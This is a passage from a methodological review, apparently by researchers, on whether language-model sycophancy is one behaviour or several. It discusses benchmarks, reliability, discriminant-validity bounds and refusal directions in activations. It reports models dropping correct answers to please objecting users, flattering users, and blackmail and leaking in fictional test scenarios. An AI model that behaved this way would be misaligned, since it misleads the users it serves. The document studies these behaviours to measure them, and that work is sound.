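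A factor analysis of the raw scores gave one dominant factor that explained 72 percent of the variance the tasks shared. Kearns suspected that it mostly reflected model size. An analysis that let size influence the factors and rescaled the scores to allow for an S-shaped relationship gave two factors of similar importance instead (41 and 36 percent). But rescaling the scores without including size gave nearly the same two factors (41 and 37 percent). The dominant factor therefore seems to have depended on the scale of the scores, and its disappearance is not evidence that it measured size.

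*Safetywashing* (2024) reported that many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability, so a higher safety score may only mean that a model is more capable. The direction of the relationship also varies. In Wang and colleagues' data, scores on two knowledge tests correlated at .60 with success on customer-service tasks but at −.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The second correlation weakened to −.16 when they expanded the sample from 21 models to 40, so researchers can't reuse a correction for general capability that was estimated on an earlier set of models.

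Controlling for capability can also be a mistake. If models give in to objections because they don't know the answer, ignorance is one cause of the behavior, not just a source of measurement error. Reporting the correlation with and without the control shows how much the result depends on this choice.

### What is easier than with people

A model that starts a fresh conversation usually has no memory of the last one, so it can answer the same question hundreds of times without getting tired or bored. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) notes that these repeated answers may be independent draws from the model's possible answers, although they come from the same parameters. *Shared Item-Level Error* supports this with its finding that the random deviations of repeated answers from one model correlated at only −.01 to .03. Spearman's correction for noise is therefore safer with models than with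 people who take two tests on the same day.

Repeating a question word for word tests only a narrow kind of reliability, because it averages out the randomness in a model's answers but leaves in every effect of the wording. Contreras put each question to each model 30 times, and the scores were almost perfectly stable. Yet the models' rankings on direct statements were unrelated to their rankings on short scenarios that measured the same tendencies (an average correlation of −.07). To draw conclusions about a tendency rather than about one set of sentences, researchers need to estimate reliability across different wordings.

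Psychologists can rarely ask people the same question in six formats, because people remember their earlier answers. Doing so is easy with language models, so researchers can fill in Campbell and Fiske's table of traits and methods completely.

A benchmark's format affects its scores, but most existing benchmarks don't vary it systematically. Desai and colleagues tested 53 models on benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Benchmarks with the same scoring format tended to rank the models similarly, and sharing a format predicted this similarity about twice as strongly as sharing the concept they were supposed to measure. When Desai and colleagues classified formats only by whether a language model does the grading, sharing a concept no longer predicted greater similarity. They found the same pattern in tests of social bias, where one benchmark's scores for gender and race agreed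 more closely than two different benchmarks' scores for gender.

### A confound in a sycophancy benchmark

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) varied prompts to check SycEval, a benchmark that measures how often models change their answers when a user objects. On mathematics problems, SycEval's creators reported sycophancy rates of 61.75 percent when the objection came before the model's answer and 56.52 percent when it came after, and they attributed the difference to timing.

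The early and late objections also differ in content. SycEval has four levels of objection, from a bare challenge to a fake citation. At the two weakest levels, the user names another answer in the early objection but only says they think the model is wrong in the late one. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a late objection that includes an answer. They measured how often the model's final answer matched the one the user had in mind, and collected 20 answers to each question in each condition. If researchers recorded only the model's most likely answer, a model that gives in a fifth of the time would appear never to give in.

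The table shows the change in percentage points for the five conditions they tested:

| Model and format | Naming an answer | Objecting early, with an answer named both times |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, free-form | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free-form | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

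Naming an answer raised the rate by 14.1 to 49.5 points. The highest figure is for the weakest objection in Llama's free-form test, whereas the table gives that test's average over all four levels. Once both objections named an answer, the timing effect reversed in three of the five conditions. In Llama's free-form test, naming an answer added close to 50 points at the two weakest levels but only a few points at the two strongest, where SycEval's late objection already names an answer. We would expect this pattern if naming caused the difference.

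This is a clear case of method variance, but we can't tell from it exactly how much of SycEval's original gap came from naming, because the audit used three small open models and SycEval tested proprietary ones. When Gupta and colleagues reran one condition from scratch, every effect was within a point of the first result, so chance is not a serious concern in that condition.

The rate also combines giving up correct answers with giving up incorrect ones. When Qwen3-4B had answered a multiple-choice question correctly, naming a wrong answer made no real difference (a rate of 1 percent, compared with 2 percent without naming). Its naming effect came from questions it had answered incorrectly, where the user named the right answer and the rate rose from 13.8 to 42.4 percent. Few people would call switching to the right answer sycophancy. Qwen2.5-3B, however, also gave up correct answers more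 often when the user named a wrong one, with the rate rising from 18.5 to 43.5 percent.

A model that adopts a user's wrong answer may not be deferring to the user. *Towards a Science of Evals for Sycophancy* (andrejfsantos, 2025) tested whether merely mentioning a wrong answer lowers accuracy. A small model's accuracy on science questions fell from 75 to 41 percent when the user stated a wrong opinion. Mentioning the wrong option in irrelevant text, for example as the name of a store, lowered accuracy by about 12 points more than similar text without the option. Subtracting those 12 points and one more for the extra words leaves about 22 of the original 34 points as sycophancy. This assumes that the effects add up, which the paper did not test.

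Gupta and colleagues found a second method effect, which came from where the prompt tells the model how to format its reply. On the same 36 questions, moving this instruction from the objection to the original question made Qwen2.5-3B give in 19.0 points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often. The instruction's wording also changed slightly, but that alone is unlikely to have affected the two models in opposite ways.

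Method effects differ from model to model, so two tests of sycophancy can rank models differently just because of how their prompts are written. An effect that was equal for all models would leave their ranking unchanged. Anyone who finds conflicting rankings, like those of Gemini, has to rule out a method effect before proposing two kinds of sycophancy.

### What models report and what they do

Researchers have given models personality questionnaires designed for people and found that the answers predict behavior poorly. One possible reason is that human traits don't describe models well. Contreras tested this by writing 300 items about things models do, such as adding disclaimers nobody asked for. The study included 25 models from 17 developers. A factor analysis of their answers gave five tendencies:

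- Responsiveness is adapting to the user and engaging with the request.
- Deference is staying within the request and withholding judgment.
- Guardedness is being cautious and refusing ambiguous requests.
- Boldness is giving original and opinionated answers.
- Verbosity is adding preambles, disclaimers and offers of further help.

The models then answered 20 ordinary user prompts five times each, which gave 2,500 responses. Three language models rated all the responses for the five tendencies, and 151 people rated 300 of them.

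| Tendency | Self-report and human ratings | Human and AI ratings | Reliability of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .59 | .47 |
| Deference | −.10 | .25 | .31 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | .63 | .62 |
| Boldness | .10 | .55 | .50 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .53 | .31 |
| Average | .09 | .51 | |

Noise is a poor explanation for the average correlation of .09. Given the measures' reliabilities, a perfect relationship would have produced a correlation between .55 and .78, but the 95% interval for the average reaches only .18. Verbosity may be an exception, since its correlation rises to .71 after correction for unreliability. However, its interval runs from −.18 to .70 even before correction, and self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (.12).

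The result resembles the gap between questionnaires and laboratory tasks in people, but other people's descriptions supported those questionnaires, while the human ratings don't support the models' self-reports. The simplest conclusion is that the questionnaire doesn't measure how guarded a model is, so there is no need to split guardedness into reported and observed constructs. Contreras acknowledges that 20 prompts may have given the models too few chances to show the tendencies, which could also weaken the correlations.

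*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) found a similar gap between models' test scores and their behavior. Scores on tests of sexism and racism correlated at .47, roughly as theory predicts. But scores on tests of sexism, racism and one moral value correlated weakly or negatively with the models' behavior on related tasks. The test scores may correlate with one another only because the tests share a method.

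A shared method may also explain another of Contreras's findings. Self-reported responsiveness correlated at .53 with ratings by language models but only .18 with ratings by people. If one language model fills in the questionnaire and another grades the behavior, their agreement could come from a shared idea of what a helpful assistant is like. The evidence is limited, because the difference between the two correlations was only just significant (p = .042) and was one of several that Contreras could have tested.

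### Directions inside a model

Researchers can also look for separate constructs inside a single model. As a model processes text, it represents each piece as a long list of numbers called activations. To find a direction for refusal, researchers average the activations for many harmful prompts and subtract the average for many harmless ones. The difference is the direction, a list of numbers that describes how the activations typically shift when a request is harmful.

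Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions v and w agree:

cos(v, w) = (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + …) / (length of v × length of w)

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For the directions (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24 / (5 × 5), or .96. A correlation is the cosine similarity of two sets of scores after subtracting each set's mean from its scores. If the directions for flattery and for giving in have a low cosine similarity, a researcher might conclude that the model produces the two behaviors in different ways.

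Noise can create that impression, just as it does for correlations. Each direction is an estimate from a limited number of prompts, and a different set would give a somewhat different direction. The yardstick is split-half similarity. Researchers divide the prompts at random into two halves, calculate the same direction from each, and compare the results. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, gives a formula for the expected value:

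split-half similarity ≈ 1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/d

Here n is the number of prompts of each kind, d is the number of activations in the list, and ρ is the distance between the two averages divided by the typical spread of a single activation. The similarity is higher with more prompts or a stronger contrast. In a small model with 1,536 activations, Varshney used 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts and measured a ρ of 33 to 61, depending on the layer. The split-half similarity was .98 to .99, so noise would poorly explain a low similarity between this model's direction and another one.

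A subtler contrast, such as flattering versus polite replies, might have a ρ of only 10. The split-half similarity would then be about .81 with 256 prompts of each kind and about .25 with 20. Suppose two directions each have a split-half similarity of .25 and a similarity of .30 to each other. Because each half uses only half the prompts, the Spearman–Brown formula for test length raises the reliability of the full estimates to .40. Spearman's correction then divides .30 by .40, which raises the similarity between the directions to .75. If the split-half similarities had been .98, the corrected value would have stayed at about .30, and the case for two directions would be much stronger. The correction can mislead if researchers subtract the same neutral prompts from both, because the shared noise can make the directions look more alike than they are.

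*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared directions computed from smaller sets of samples with a direction computed from 500. For most datasets, the similarity was above .90 with 100 samples and above .95 with 150. The smaller sets were apparently part of the 500, which raises the similarity. Under Varshney's assumptions about noise, a similarity of .90 would mean that directions from two separate sets of 100 have a similarity of only about .76.

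High split-half similarity does not show what a direction represents. Varshney took the harmful prompts from one collection and the harmless prompts from another, and the two collections may also differ in topic and style. Both halves would contain those differences, so a direction that partly reflected style would still be very stable.

Steering tests whether adding a direction to a model's activations while it writes changes its behavior, for instance by making it refuse more often. Because steering is an intervention, it could in principle produce a double dissociation, in which one direction changes only flattery and another changes only how often the model gives in.

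However, steering is often unreliable. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), steering shifted the models' answers in the intended direction on average, but 29 to 43 percent of samples moved the opposite way. Steering worked better when the activation differences from the examples pointed in similar directions. So when a flattery direction doesn't change how often a model gives in, this suggests separate mechanisms only if the same direction reliably changes flattery.

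## What should a study show before it calls a model behavior non-unitary?

Suppose researchers test 24 language models and find a correlation of only .20 between how often the models give in to false objections and how much they flatter their users. Sycophancy might be two separate tendencies, but the low correlation could also come from noise, differences between the tests, or a general tendency that includes more specific ones. Each of the eight criteria below guards against one error in choosing among these explanations.

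The list is a synthesis, not a published standard, though much of it is established practice in psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a set of guidelines from the American Educational Research Association (AERA) and its partners, covers criteria 2, 4 and 6 and part of 7 under evidence on a test's reliability, its internal structure and its relations to similar and different measures. Organizational researchers already use bounds like the one in criterion 3. Criterion 5 treats capability much as psychologists treat general speed. Criteria 1 and 8 apply ordinary rules of research design to language models, and Lin recommends similar steps. The new part is requiring a study to meet all eight criteria before it calls a behavior non-unitary.

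### 1. State the claim and the unit of analysis

Before collecting data, researchers should write down what they mean by sycophancy, which results would count as a split, and whether the claim is about models, prompts or checkpoints. Otherwise they may report a claim they didn't test. For example, a weak correlation across 24 models suggests that a model's flattery is a poor guide to how often it gives in, but it doesn't show that a model trained to flatter less would still give in as often. If sycophancy is defined only as a checklist of unwanted behaviors, it is a composite, and weak correlations are no reason to split it.

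Deciding in advance also stops researchers from picking the weakest of many correlations. Ten benchmarks form 45 pairs. Even if the true correlation for every pair is .60, the lowest of the 45 correlations measured across 24 models will typically be near .30. Collecting answers from language models costs so little that researchers can try many prompts, settings and scoring rules. Lin therefore recommends naming one or a few main comparisons beforehand and labeling the rest as exploratory.

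### 2. Report the reliability of each measure

Unless a study reports reliabilities, readers can't tell a real distinction from noise. For language models, Lin distinguishes three kinds of reliability: agreement between repeated runs of the same prompt, agreement between differently worded prompts, and stability across settings and model versions. Turning off the deliberate randomness in a model's answers doesn't remove the need for these checks, because the answers can still vary slightly from run to run and other wordings remain untested.

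A small change in wording can greatly change a model's score. In an example that Lin cites, GPT-4's accuracy on a false-belief test fell from 97.5 percent to 0 when the story placed an object on a box instead of in it.

The conclusion can depend on which kind of reliability a study uses. Suppose that both tests in the example have a reliability of .98 across repeated runs, but only .50 and .45 across wordings. Spearman's correction leaves the correlation at .20 if it uses the reliabilities across runs, but raises it to .42 if it uses those across wordings. A claim about a general tendency to flatter requires the reliabilities across wordings, estimated from the same models as the correlation.

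### 3. Set a bound and show that the upper limit lies below it

Researchers should decide in advance how high a correlation would still allow a split, then show that the whole confidence interval for the corrected correlation lies below that bound. A corrected correlation of .42 is not enough by itself to show that there are two behaviors, because the estimate may be too uncertain to support any conclusion.

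The most useful guidance on the bound is in Rönkkö and Cho's *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity* (2022). They judge discriminant validity by the corrected correlation. They also reviewed three leading journals in organizational research and found that some studies had tested whether a correlation differed from 0, and others whether it differed from 1.

Rönkkö and Cho classify the correlation between two measures by the upper limit of its 95% confidence interval. They see no problem distinguishing the measures if the limit is below .80, a marginal problem from .80 to .90, a moderate one from .90 to 1, and a severe one at 1 or above, where the data can't distinguish them. They reject 0 as a cutoff because distinct constructs can be related. Testing whether the correlation is below 1 is too weak, since with enough data even a correlation of .97 will be significantly below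 1.

In the example, the observed correlation of .20 has an interval from −.22 to .56. Dividing both limits by √(.50 × .45) gives an interval for the corrected correlation of −.47 to 1.18, so the two behaviors could be identical, unrelated or moderately opposed. The table shows how better data would help if the corrected correlation stayed at .42. Making the tests four times as long would raise their reliabilities to .80 and .77, and the observed correlation to .33.

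| Data | Observed correlation | Interval for the corrected correlation | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 models, original tests | .20 | −.47 to 1.18 | Severe problem |
| 60 models, original tests | .20 | −.12 to .91 | Moderate problem |
| 24 models, longer tests | .33 | −.11 to .83 | Marginal problem |
| 60 models, longer tests | .33 | .11 to .69 | No problem |

Longer tests alone can't replace a larger sample. With 24 models, even perfectly reliable tests would leave the interval's upper limit at about .71. The intervals are also too narrow because they treat the reliabilities as known and the models as independent. A real study should resample its models many times and recalculate the reliabilities and the corrected correlation each time. Rönkkö and Cho consider this method, the bootstrap, a partial solution to the difficulty of calculating such intervals.

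The cutoffs come from custom. Rönkkö and Cho found that one team had diagnosed a problem when job satisfaction and commitment to an employer correlated at .91, while another saw none when the same two attributes correlated at .78. Researchers disagreed about correlations between .80 and .90. Some accepted self-esteem and optimism as distinct at .83, while others criticized grit as redundant with conscientiousness at .84.

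No customary bound exists for language models. A bound of .80 is a reasonable default, but two behaviors that correlate at .80 share 64 percent of their true variance, so a correlation just below the bound would support only the claim that they are not the same. A correlation above the bound doesn't prove that they are the same. Rönkkö and Cho point out that biological sex and gender identity can correlate above .99, though one is a biological property and the other a psychological one.

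"Less than perfectly correlated" is also a much weaker claim than "unrelated". With 60 models and the longer tests, the interval excludes both .80 and 0, so the two behaviors are distinct but related. In the other three rows the interval includes 0, but this doesn't show that the behaviors are unrelated. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, warns that a nonsignificant result may only mean the study was too small. He found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, most of which based that claim on a nonsignificant result.

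To support a claim of no relationship, researchers can use an equivalence test. They choose a lower bound L and an upper bound U, between which a correlation would be too small to matter, and try to rule out everything beyond them. For an observed correlation r across N models, both of these conditions must hold:

(z(r) − z(L)) × √(N − 3) ≥ 1.645

(z(r) − z(U)) × √(N − 3) ≤ −1.645

where z(r) = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)). This amounts to checking that the 90% interval lies entirely between the bounds. If the bounds refer to the corrected correlation, researchers first multiply them by √(R₁R₂).

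Such tests need a lot of data. Suppose that two behaviors are truly unrelated and the bounds for the corrected correlation are −.30 and .30. To have an 80 percent chance of passing, a study would need about 420 independent models with the original tests, or about 150 with the longer ones. Few teams could find that many. It is more realistic to show that two behaviors are unrelated across prompts, because researchers can write hundreds of them, but the finding would then apply to prompts rather than models.

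Lakens suggests that researchers who have no better basis for their bounds use the smallest effect their study can reliably detect. This is sensible in many fields, but here it would make the bounds too wide. With 24 models, the bounds for the observed correlation would be about −.56 and .56. Even two identical behaviors would correlate at only .47 on the original tests, so a study using these bounds would classify them as unrelated.

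### 4. Cross the behaviors with the methods

If researchers measure giving in with multiple-choice questions and flattery with free conversation, they may mistake a difference between the formats for a difference between the behaviors. The smallest adequate design is to measure both behaviors in both formats. Scores for each behavior should then correlate across formats, and more strongly than they correlate with scores for the other behavior.

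*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied such a design to language models. It used three methods to measure six traits of the personas that models adopt when they play a user. It ran 360 checks on one data set, with 75 personas in each combination of answering model and way of constructing the persona. In 99 percent of the checks, two measures of the same trait correlated significantly above zero. But only 79 percent also passed the comparison with different traits measured by different methods, and 71 percent passed the comparison with different traits measured by the same method. All three conditions held in 68 percent.

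The average correlation between methods was .73, which alone would have made every trait look well measured. The failures depended on the trait. On two other data sets, respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every check, while creative imagination and intellectual curiosity often could not be distinguished from other traits. The results concern differences between personas, not models, but they show that the full set of comparisons is practical.

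Weak correlations between different behaviors are evidence that the behaviors are distinct only if measures of the same behavior agree. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compared two automated ways of building psychological profiles. Measures of the same trait correlated at .01 to .12, with an average of .06, and measures of different traits correlated about as weakly. The paper takes the second result as a sign that neither method confuses distinct constructs, but two sets of random numbers would produce the same pattern.

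### 5. Control for capability, baseline accuracy, and floor and ceiling effects

Researchers should report the correlation between two behaviors with and without a control for general capability. To claim that the behaviors are unrelated after controlling for capability, they need an equivalence test for that result too. Harlan Campbell (2020) proposes one for semipartial correlations, which relate two variables after removing the influence of other variables from one of the two.

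Baseline accuracy, which is how often a model answers correctly before anyone objects, can distort sycophancy scores even when models are equally likely to give in. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 30, and each abandons a tenth of its correct answers when a user objects. The first model gives up nine correct answers and the second gives up three. If the score divides these by all 100 questions, the more accurate model seems three times as sycophantic. Dividing by the number of initially correct answers removes the difference, though the questions the less accurate model gets right may be easier.

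Floor and ceiling effects occur when many models get the lowest or highest possible score. Rönkkö and Cho compare two thermometers that measure the same temperature. One works only above freezing, the other works only below it, and each shows zero outside its range. The two thermometers' readings correlate at only about .45.

Benchmarks can fail in the same way. One test of giving in might use objections so mild that the more resistant half of the models never give in, while another uses objections so aggressive that the less resistant half always do. Each test would then distinguish among only half of the models, and the two would correlate weakly even though both measure resistance to objections. Spearman's correction can't fix this, because both tests could be highly reliable. Researchers can avoid the problem by varying the strength of the objections within each test, and they should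 report how many models score at or near 0 and 100 percent.

### 6. Compare one-factor, separate-factor and hierarchical models

A study that tests only one structure will often find that it fits. All four factor models that Kearns compared fit acceptably by the usual standards, although one had a single dominant factor and another had two of similar size. Researchers should therefore fit at least a one-factor model, a model with separate factors and a hierarchical model to the same data, and report every model they can't reject. Two behaviors are too few to test a hierarchical model.

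Two earlier studies that Kearns describes show how much can depend on the comparison. One analyzed 29 language models and identified three abilities: language modeling, reasoning and comprehension. Comprehension correlated at .43 with language modeling and at .51 with reasoning, so a general factor might have explained part of the same results. The other study analyzed 591 language models. It could not fit a statistical model that divided the benchmarks among abilities from a theory of human intelligence, but it found a general factor behind every benchmark and a narrower one. The studies used different benchmarks and methods, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the first doesn't yet justify concluding that language models have three separate abilities.

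Small samples make these comparisons weak. Contreras tested whether one common factor could explain the self-reports, human ratings and AI ratings of responsiveness. If it did, with no negative loadings, the correlation between self-reports and human ratings would have to be at least as high as the product of the other two correlations:

r(self, human) ≥ r(self, AI) × r(human, AI)

A single factor would predict a correlation of .53 × .59, or .31, and the observed correlation was only .18. But the interval for the shortfall included zero, and Contreras appropriately concluded that 25 models were too few to reject the one-factor explanation.

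A model's good fit isn't conclusive even with a larger sample. Albritton reviewed 849 organizational science articles and ran a simulation with 325,000 iterations. The results raised doubts about how well confirmatory factor analysis, the standard way of testing such models, identifies unitary constructs.

### 7. Show that the parts differ in prediction or response to intervention

The difference between two factors may not matter in practice, so researchers should show that the proposed parts predict different outcomes or respond differently to an intervention. For example, how often a model gives in might predict how often users leave a conversation with a false belief, while how often it flatters might predict how much users overrate their own work. Both scores together should also predict these outcomes better than a longer test of one behavior would.

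For intervention, researchers could train one copy of a model to flatter less and another to hold its ground. The first two rows of results in this invented example would support a split:

| Version of the model | Gives in | Flatters |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 60% |
| Trained to flatter less | 39% | 25% |
| Trained to hold its ground | 15% | 58% |
| Trained on neither, but to give short answers | 40% | 45% |

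The last row needs careful interpretation. Short answers leave less room for praise, so part of the fall in flattery after training could come from brevity. Comparing the trained model with one trained only to be brief helps separate the effect of brevity from the other effects of training.

Researchers also need to test the difference between the effects directly. Suppose that training lowers flattery by 10 points and giving in by 6 points, each with a standard error of 4.5. Only the first effect is statistically significant. But the difference between them is 4 points, with a standard error of about 6.4 if the errors are independent, so the results are not good evidence that the training affected the behaviors differently.

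A study can meet this criterion with either prediction or intervention, since researchers can't retrain or steer many commercial models. Lin requires evidence from interventions on a model's internal workings only for claims that the model shares mechanisms with the human mind, not for descriptions of its behavior. But a study that relies on prediction alone should claim only that the patterns of behavior are distinct, and leave open whether the model produces them in different ways.

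### 8. Replicate across model families

A split may reflect one developer's way of training models. Contreras checked for this by leaving out one developer at a time, repeating the factor analysis, and measuring the congruence of each factor. Congruence is the cosine similarity between a factor's old and new loadings, and factors with a congruence of .95 or more count as equivalent. In a typical repeat, even the factor that changed most had a congruence of about .98. But when Contreras left out OpenAI's four models, the congruence of the verbosity factor fell to .61, so the case for verbosity as a separate tendency depended heavily on one developer.

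Similarity among models from the same family can also raise the upper limit of the corrected correlation. If the 60 models in the example come from 20 families whose members are almost identical, the study has closer to 20 independent observations, and the limit rises from .69 to about .86, above the bound of .80.

A study should at least repeat its analysis with each model family left out in turn. A stronger test applies the same measures and bound to families that weren't used to develop them. If the split appears in only some families, researchers can still report it for those families. Lin advises against assuming that a result from one family holds for another, and treats comparisons of fewer than five independent models as essentially descriptive.

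### Is the standard too strict for practical use?

Few teams can test 60 independent models, and a developer who wants to know whether an update made a chatbot more flattering can't wait for a study that large. The developer only needs a separate score for flattery, though, and can report one without proving that flattery is a separate construct. Educational testing has long made this distinction. A mathematics exam can report a geometry score without implying that geometry is a distinct mental ability.

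*A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value* (Feinberg and Wainer, 2014) sets two conditions for reporting a subscore, which is a score on part of a test. The subscore must be reliable enough that users aren't responding to noise, and it must contain information that the rest of the test doesn't. *When Can Subscores Have Value?* (Haberman, 2008) proposed guidelines based on the size of prediction errors. In effect, a subscore is worth reporting if it estimates a person's true score on that part of the test better than the total score does. *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing* (Sinharay, 2019) describes Haberman's method as one of the most popular and shows how to add significance tests to it.

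Feinberg and Wainer used a large simulation to find a simple approximation:

value = 1.15 + 0.51R − 0.67ρ

Here R is the subscore's reliability, and ρ is its corrected correlation with the rest of the test. A value above 1 means the subscore adds information. In an exam for doctors in training, one subscore had a reliability of .86 and a corrected correlation of .41, which gives 1.3. Another had a reliability of .73 but a corrected correlation of .97, which gives .9, so reporting it would have been misleading.

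For the 24 models and the original tests, the value is 1.12 for giving in and 1.10 for flattery. Both scores therefore seem worth reporting, but only provisionally. The same data can't rule out that the two behaviors are one, with a true correlation of 1, which would lower both values to about .7. With the longer tests, separate scores are worth reporting if the corrected correlation is below about .81. That covers nearly the whole interval for 24 models, which ends at .83. The equation comes from exams for people, so these figures are only a rough guide for language models.

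Even this lower standard excludes many scores. *Calculating the number of marks needed in a subtest* reports an analysis of 94 subtests from 25 tests in which only 16 added value beyond the total.

Researchers who want to introduce a new construct should meet the stricter standard, because a field's researchers may keep using an unhelpful construct for decades, while a developer can drop an unhelpful subscore from the next report. *Read My Lips* (2025) describes the proliferation of constructs as a threat to the future of organizational psychology.

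### Four possible verdicts

A study that applies the eight criteria can reach one of four conclusions. "General plus specific" keeps the original construct and adds narrower ones, while "separate" replaces it with the narrower ones. Separate behaviors may still correlate, but something other than a shared tendency must explain the correlation.

A study also needs strong evidence to call a behavior unitary. If giving in and flattery were the same, a study with 60 models and the longer tests would typically find a lower limit of about .84 for their corrected correlation, just above a bound of .80. With 24 models, the lower limit would be about .71, and the study would have to leave the question undecided.

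| Verdict | Correlations | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unitary | The whole interval for the corrected correlation lies above the bound, across methods and families | One factor is enough, and the parts have similar outcomes and respond together to interventions |
| General plus specific | The whole interval lies below the bound but above zero, and the correlation survives changes of method and controls for capability | A general factor replicates when researchers change the tests, and the parts also differ in prediction or response to intervention |
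| Separate | The whole interval lies below the bound, and any remaining correlation passes an equivalence test or has another explanation, such as capability | The parts differ in prediction or response to intervention, and the difference replicates across families |
| Undecided | The interval includes the bound, the reliabilities are unknown, or the result changes with the method, the controls or the families | The evidence is missing or contradictory |

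## Does the published evidence split sycophancy?

Some of the evidence for splitting sycophancy comes from benchmarks that compare models, and some from experiments inside a single model. A split in one kind of evidence doesn't imply a split in the other.

### Benchmarks that disagree

Syco-bench is a public benchmark with four tests of how much models flatter and defer to their users:

- Picking Sides tests how much a model favors the user over a friend in an argument.
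- Mirroring tests how far the model's position moves with the user's.
- Attribution Bias tests whether the model prefers an idea when it is the user's.
- Delusion Acceptance tests how readily the model plays along with delusional statements.

Models differ substantially on each test, but the relationships between the tests are "generally weak". The benchmark paper offers two explanations. Each test may capture a fairly independent aspect of sycophancy, or some tests may not measure sycophancy well. For example, a model that plays along with a delusion may be deferring to the user, or it may have taken the message as an invitation to role-play.

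Noise is a third possibility, especially for Mirroring and Attribution Bias, which depend on difference scores. The benchmark also tests each model with and without the system prompt from its provider's website. Counting both versions as separate models would make a correlation seem more certain than it is.

Even without noise, weak correlations wouldn't rule out a single source, because each test might depend only modestly on it. A better check is whether the six correlations fit a one-factor model.

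The conflicting rankings of Gemini look like stronger evidence, because noise is more likely to make a ranking unclear than to reverse it. *SycEval* tested three models on mathematics and medical questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest rate of sycophancy (62.47 percent) and ChatGPT-4o the lowest (56.71 percent). *ELEPHANT* tested 11 models on requests for advice and measured how much they protected the user's desired self-image. The models did this 45 percentage points more than people on average, and Gemini was the least sycophantic model.

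The reversal is weak evidence because *SycEval* tested only three models. If the two rankings were unrelated, the model ranked first in one would still rank last in the other a third of the time. Gemini's lead over ChatGPT was also less than six points, and Gupta and colleagues found that naming an answer in the user's objection could change a model's rate by 14 points or more.

Sycophancy scores also vary between versions of Gemini. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) used a language model to grade eight versions on prompts that demanded praise. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most sycophantic, the averages ranged from 2.41 for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite to 4.15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A conflict between two benchmarks is hard to interpret unless both tested the same version.

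*SycEval* counted 58.19 percent of all cases as sycophancy, but in about three quarters of those (43.52 percent of all cases), the model changed a wrong answer to a correct one. A model could therefore rank as highly sycophantic because it accepted good corrections. A fairer comparison with *ELEPHANT* would use only changes from a correct answer to a wrong one, which made up 14.66 percent of all cases.

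*Not Your Typical Sycophant* (2026) objects more generally that other biases may produce the behavior earlier tests count as sycophancy. Its test presents a factual question as a bet between the user and a friend, so both answers appear in the same prompt.

Ye and colleagues attribute the reversal to what the benchmarks measure. They argue that developers now train models to withstand factual objections, while training may still reward models for validating people who ask for advice. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require running both benchmarks on many of the same models.

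### What experts disagree about

Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers on sycophancy from 2023 to 2026. They classified behaviors by whether the model responds to the user's position or to the user as a person, and by whether it does so explicitly or through tone, framing and omission. Forty-four of the papers covered explicit agreement with a user's factual errors, and only one covered implicit deference to the user's abilities or character.

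They then asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviors from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to 3 (highly sycophantic). About 94 percent of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems, but they disagreed about what it includes. The table shows the average ratings:

| Behavior directed at | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| The user's position | 1.13 | 1.20 |
| The user as a person | 1.15 | 0.14 |

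Experts generally considered unwarranted praise sycophantic (1.74), but they were nearly neutral about deference that a model conveys through its tone (0.21).

The reliability of a single expert's ratings was .184, while that of the average across all 106 experts was .960. Ye and colleagues see this gap as evidence that the construct is fragmented. But the Spearman–Brown formula turns .184 into .960 for any 106 raters, whatever the reason for their disagreement, so the gap adds no evidence beyond the low single-expert reliability. That low reliability reflects real differences of opinion, but also some experts' habit of giving higher ratings overall and the noise in single answers.

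The survey is good evidence that researchers use the word "sycophancy" differently, and a good reason for benchmarks to name the specific behavior they measure. It doesn't show whether the behaviors have a common source in models, because people can disagree about which behaviors count as sycophancy even if all of them have the same cause.

### Evidence for a common tendency

*Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five ways of measuring sycophancy and reports that none of the studies reviewed had measured how people perceive it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire that measures this perception, developed with three samples totaling 877 people. Each person read a conversation and rated the chatbot. The eight items in the final questionnaire formed three factors: uncritical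 agreement, obsequiousness (flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement.

The factors correlated at .27 to .62 in the second sample and .44 to .58 in the third. Omega hierarchical, the general factor's share of the variance in the total score, was .70 and .61, respectively. A one-factor model fit significantly worse than the three-factor model. Taken at face value, these results support a general tendency that includes more specific ones.

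However, the researchers' instructions to the chatbots created much of the overlap. In these two samples, they had told some chatbots to agree with and flatter the user, and others to challenge the user's view. Such instructions make agreement and flattery correlate even if a model left to itself would often show one without the other. If the two groups are the same size, the correlation among chatbots with the same instructions is

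r_within = (r s₁s₂ − d₁d₂/4) / (w₁w₂)

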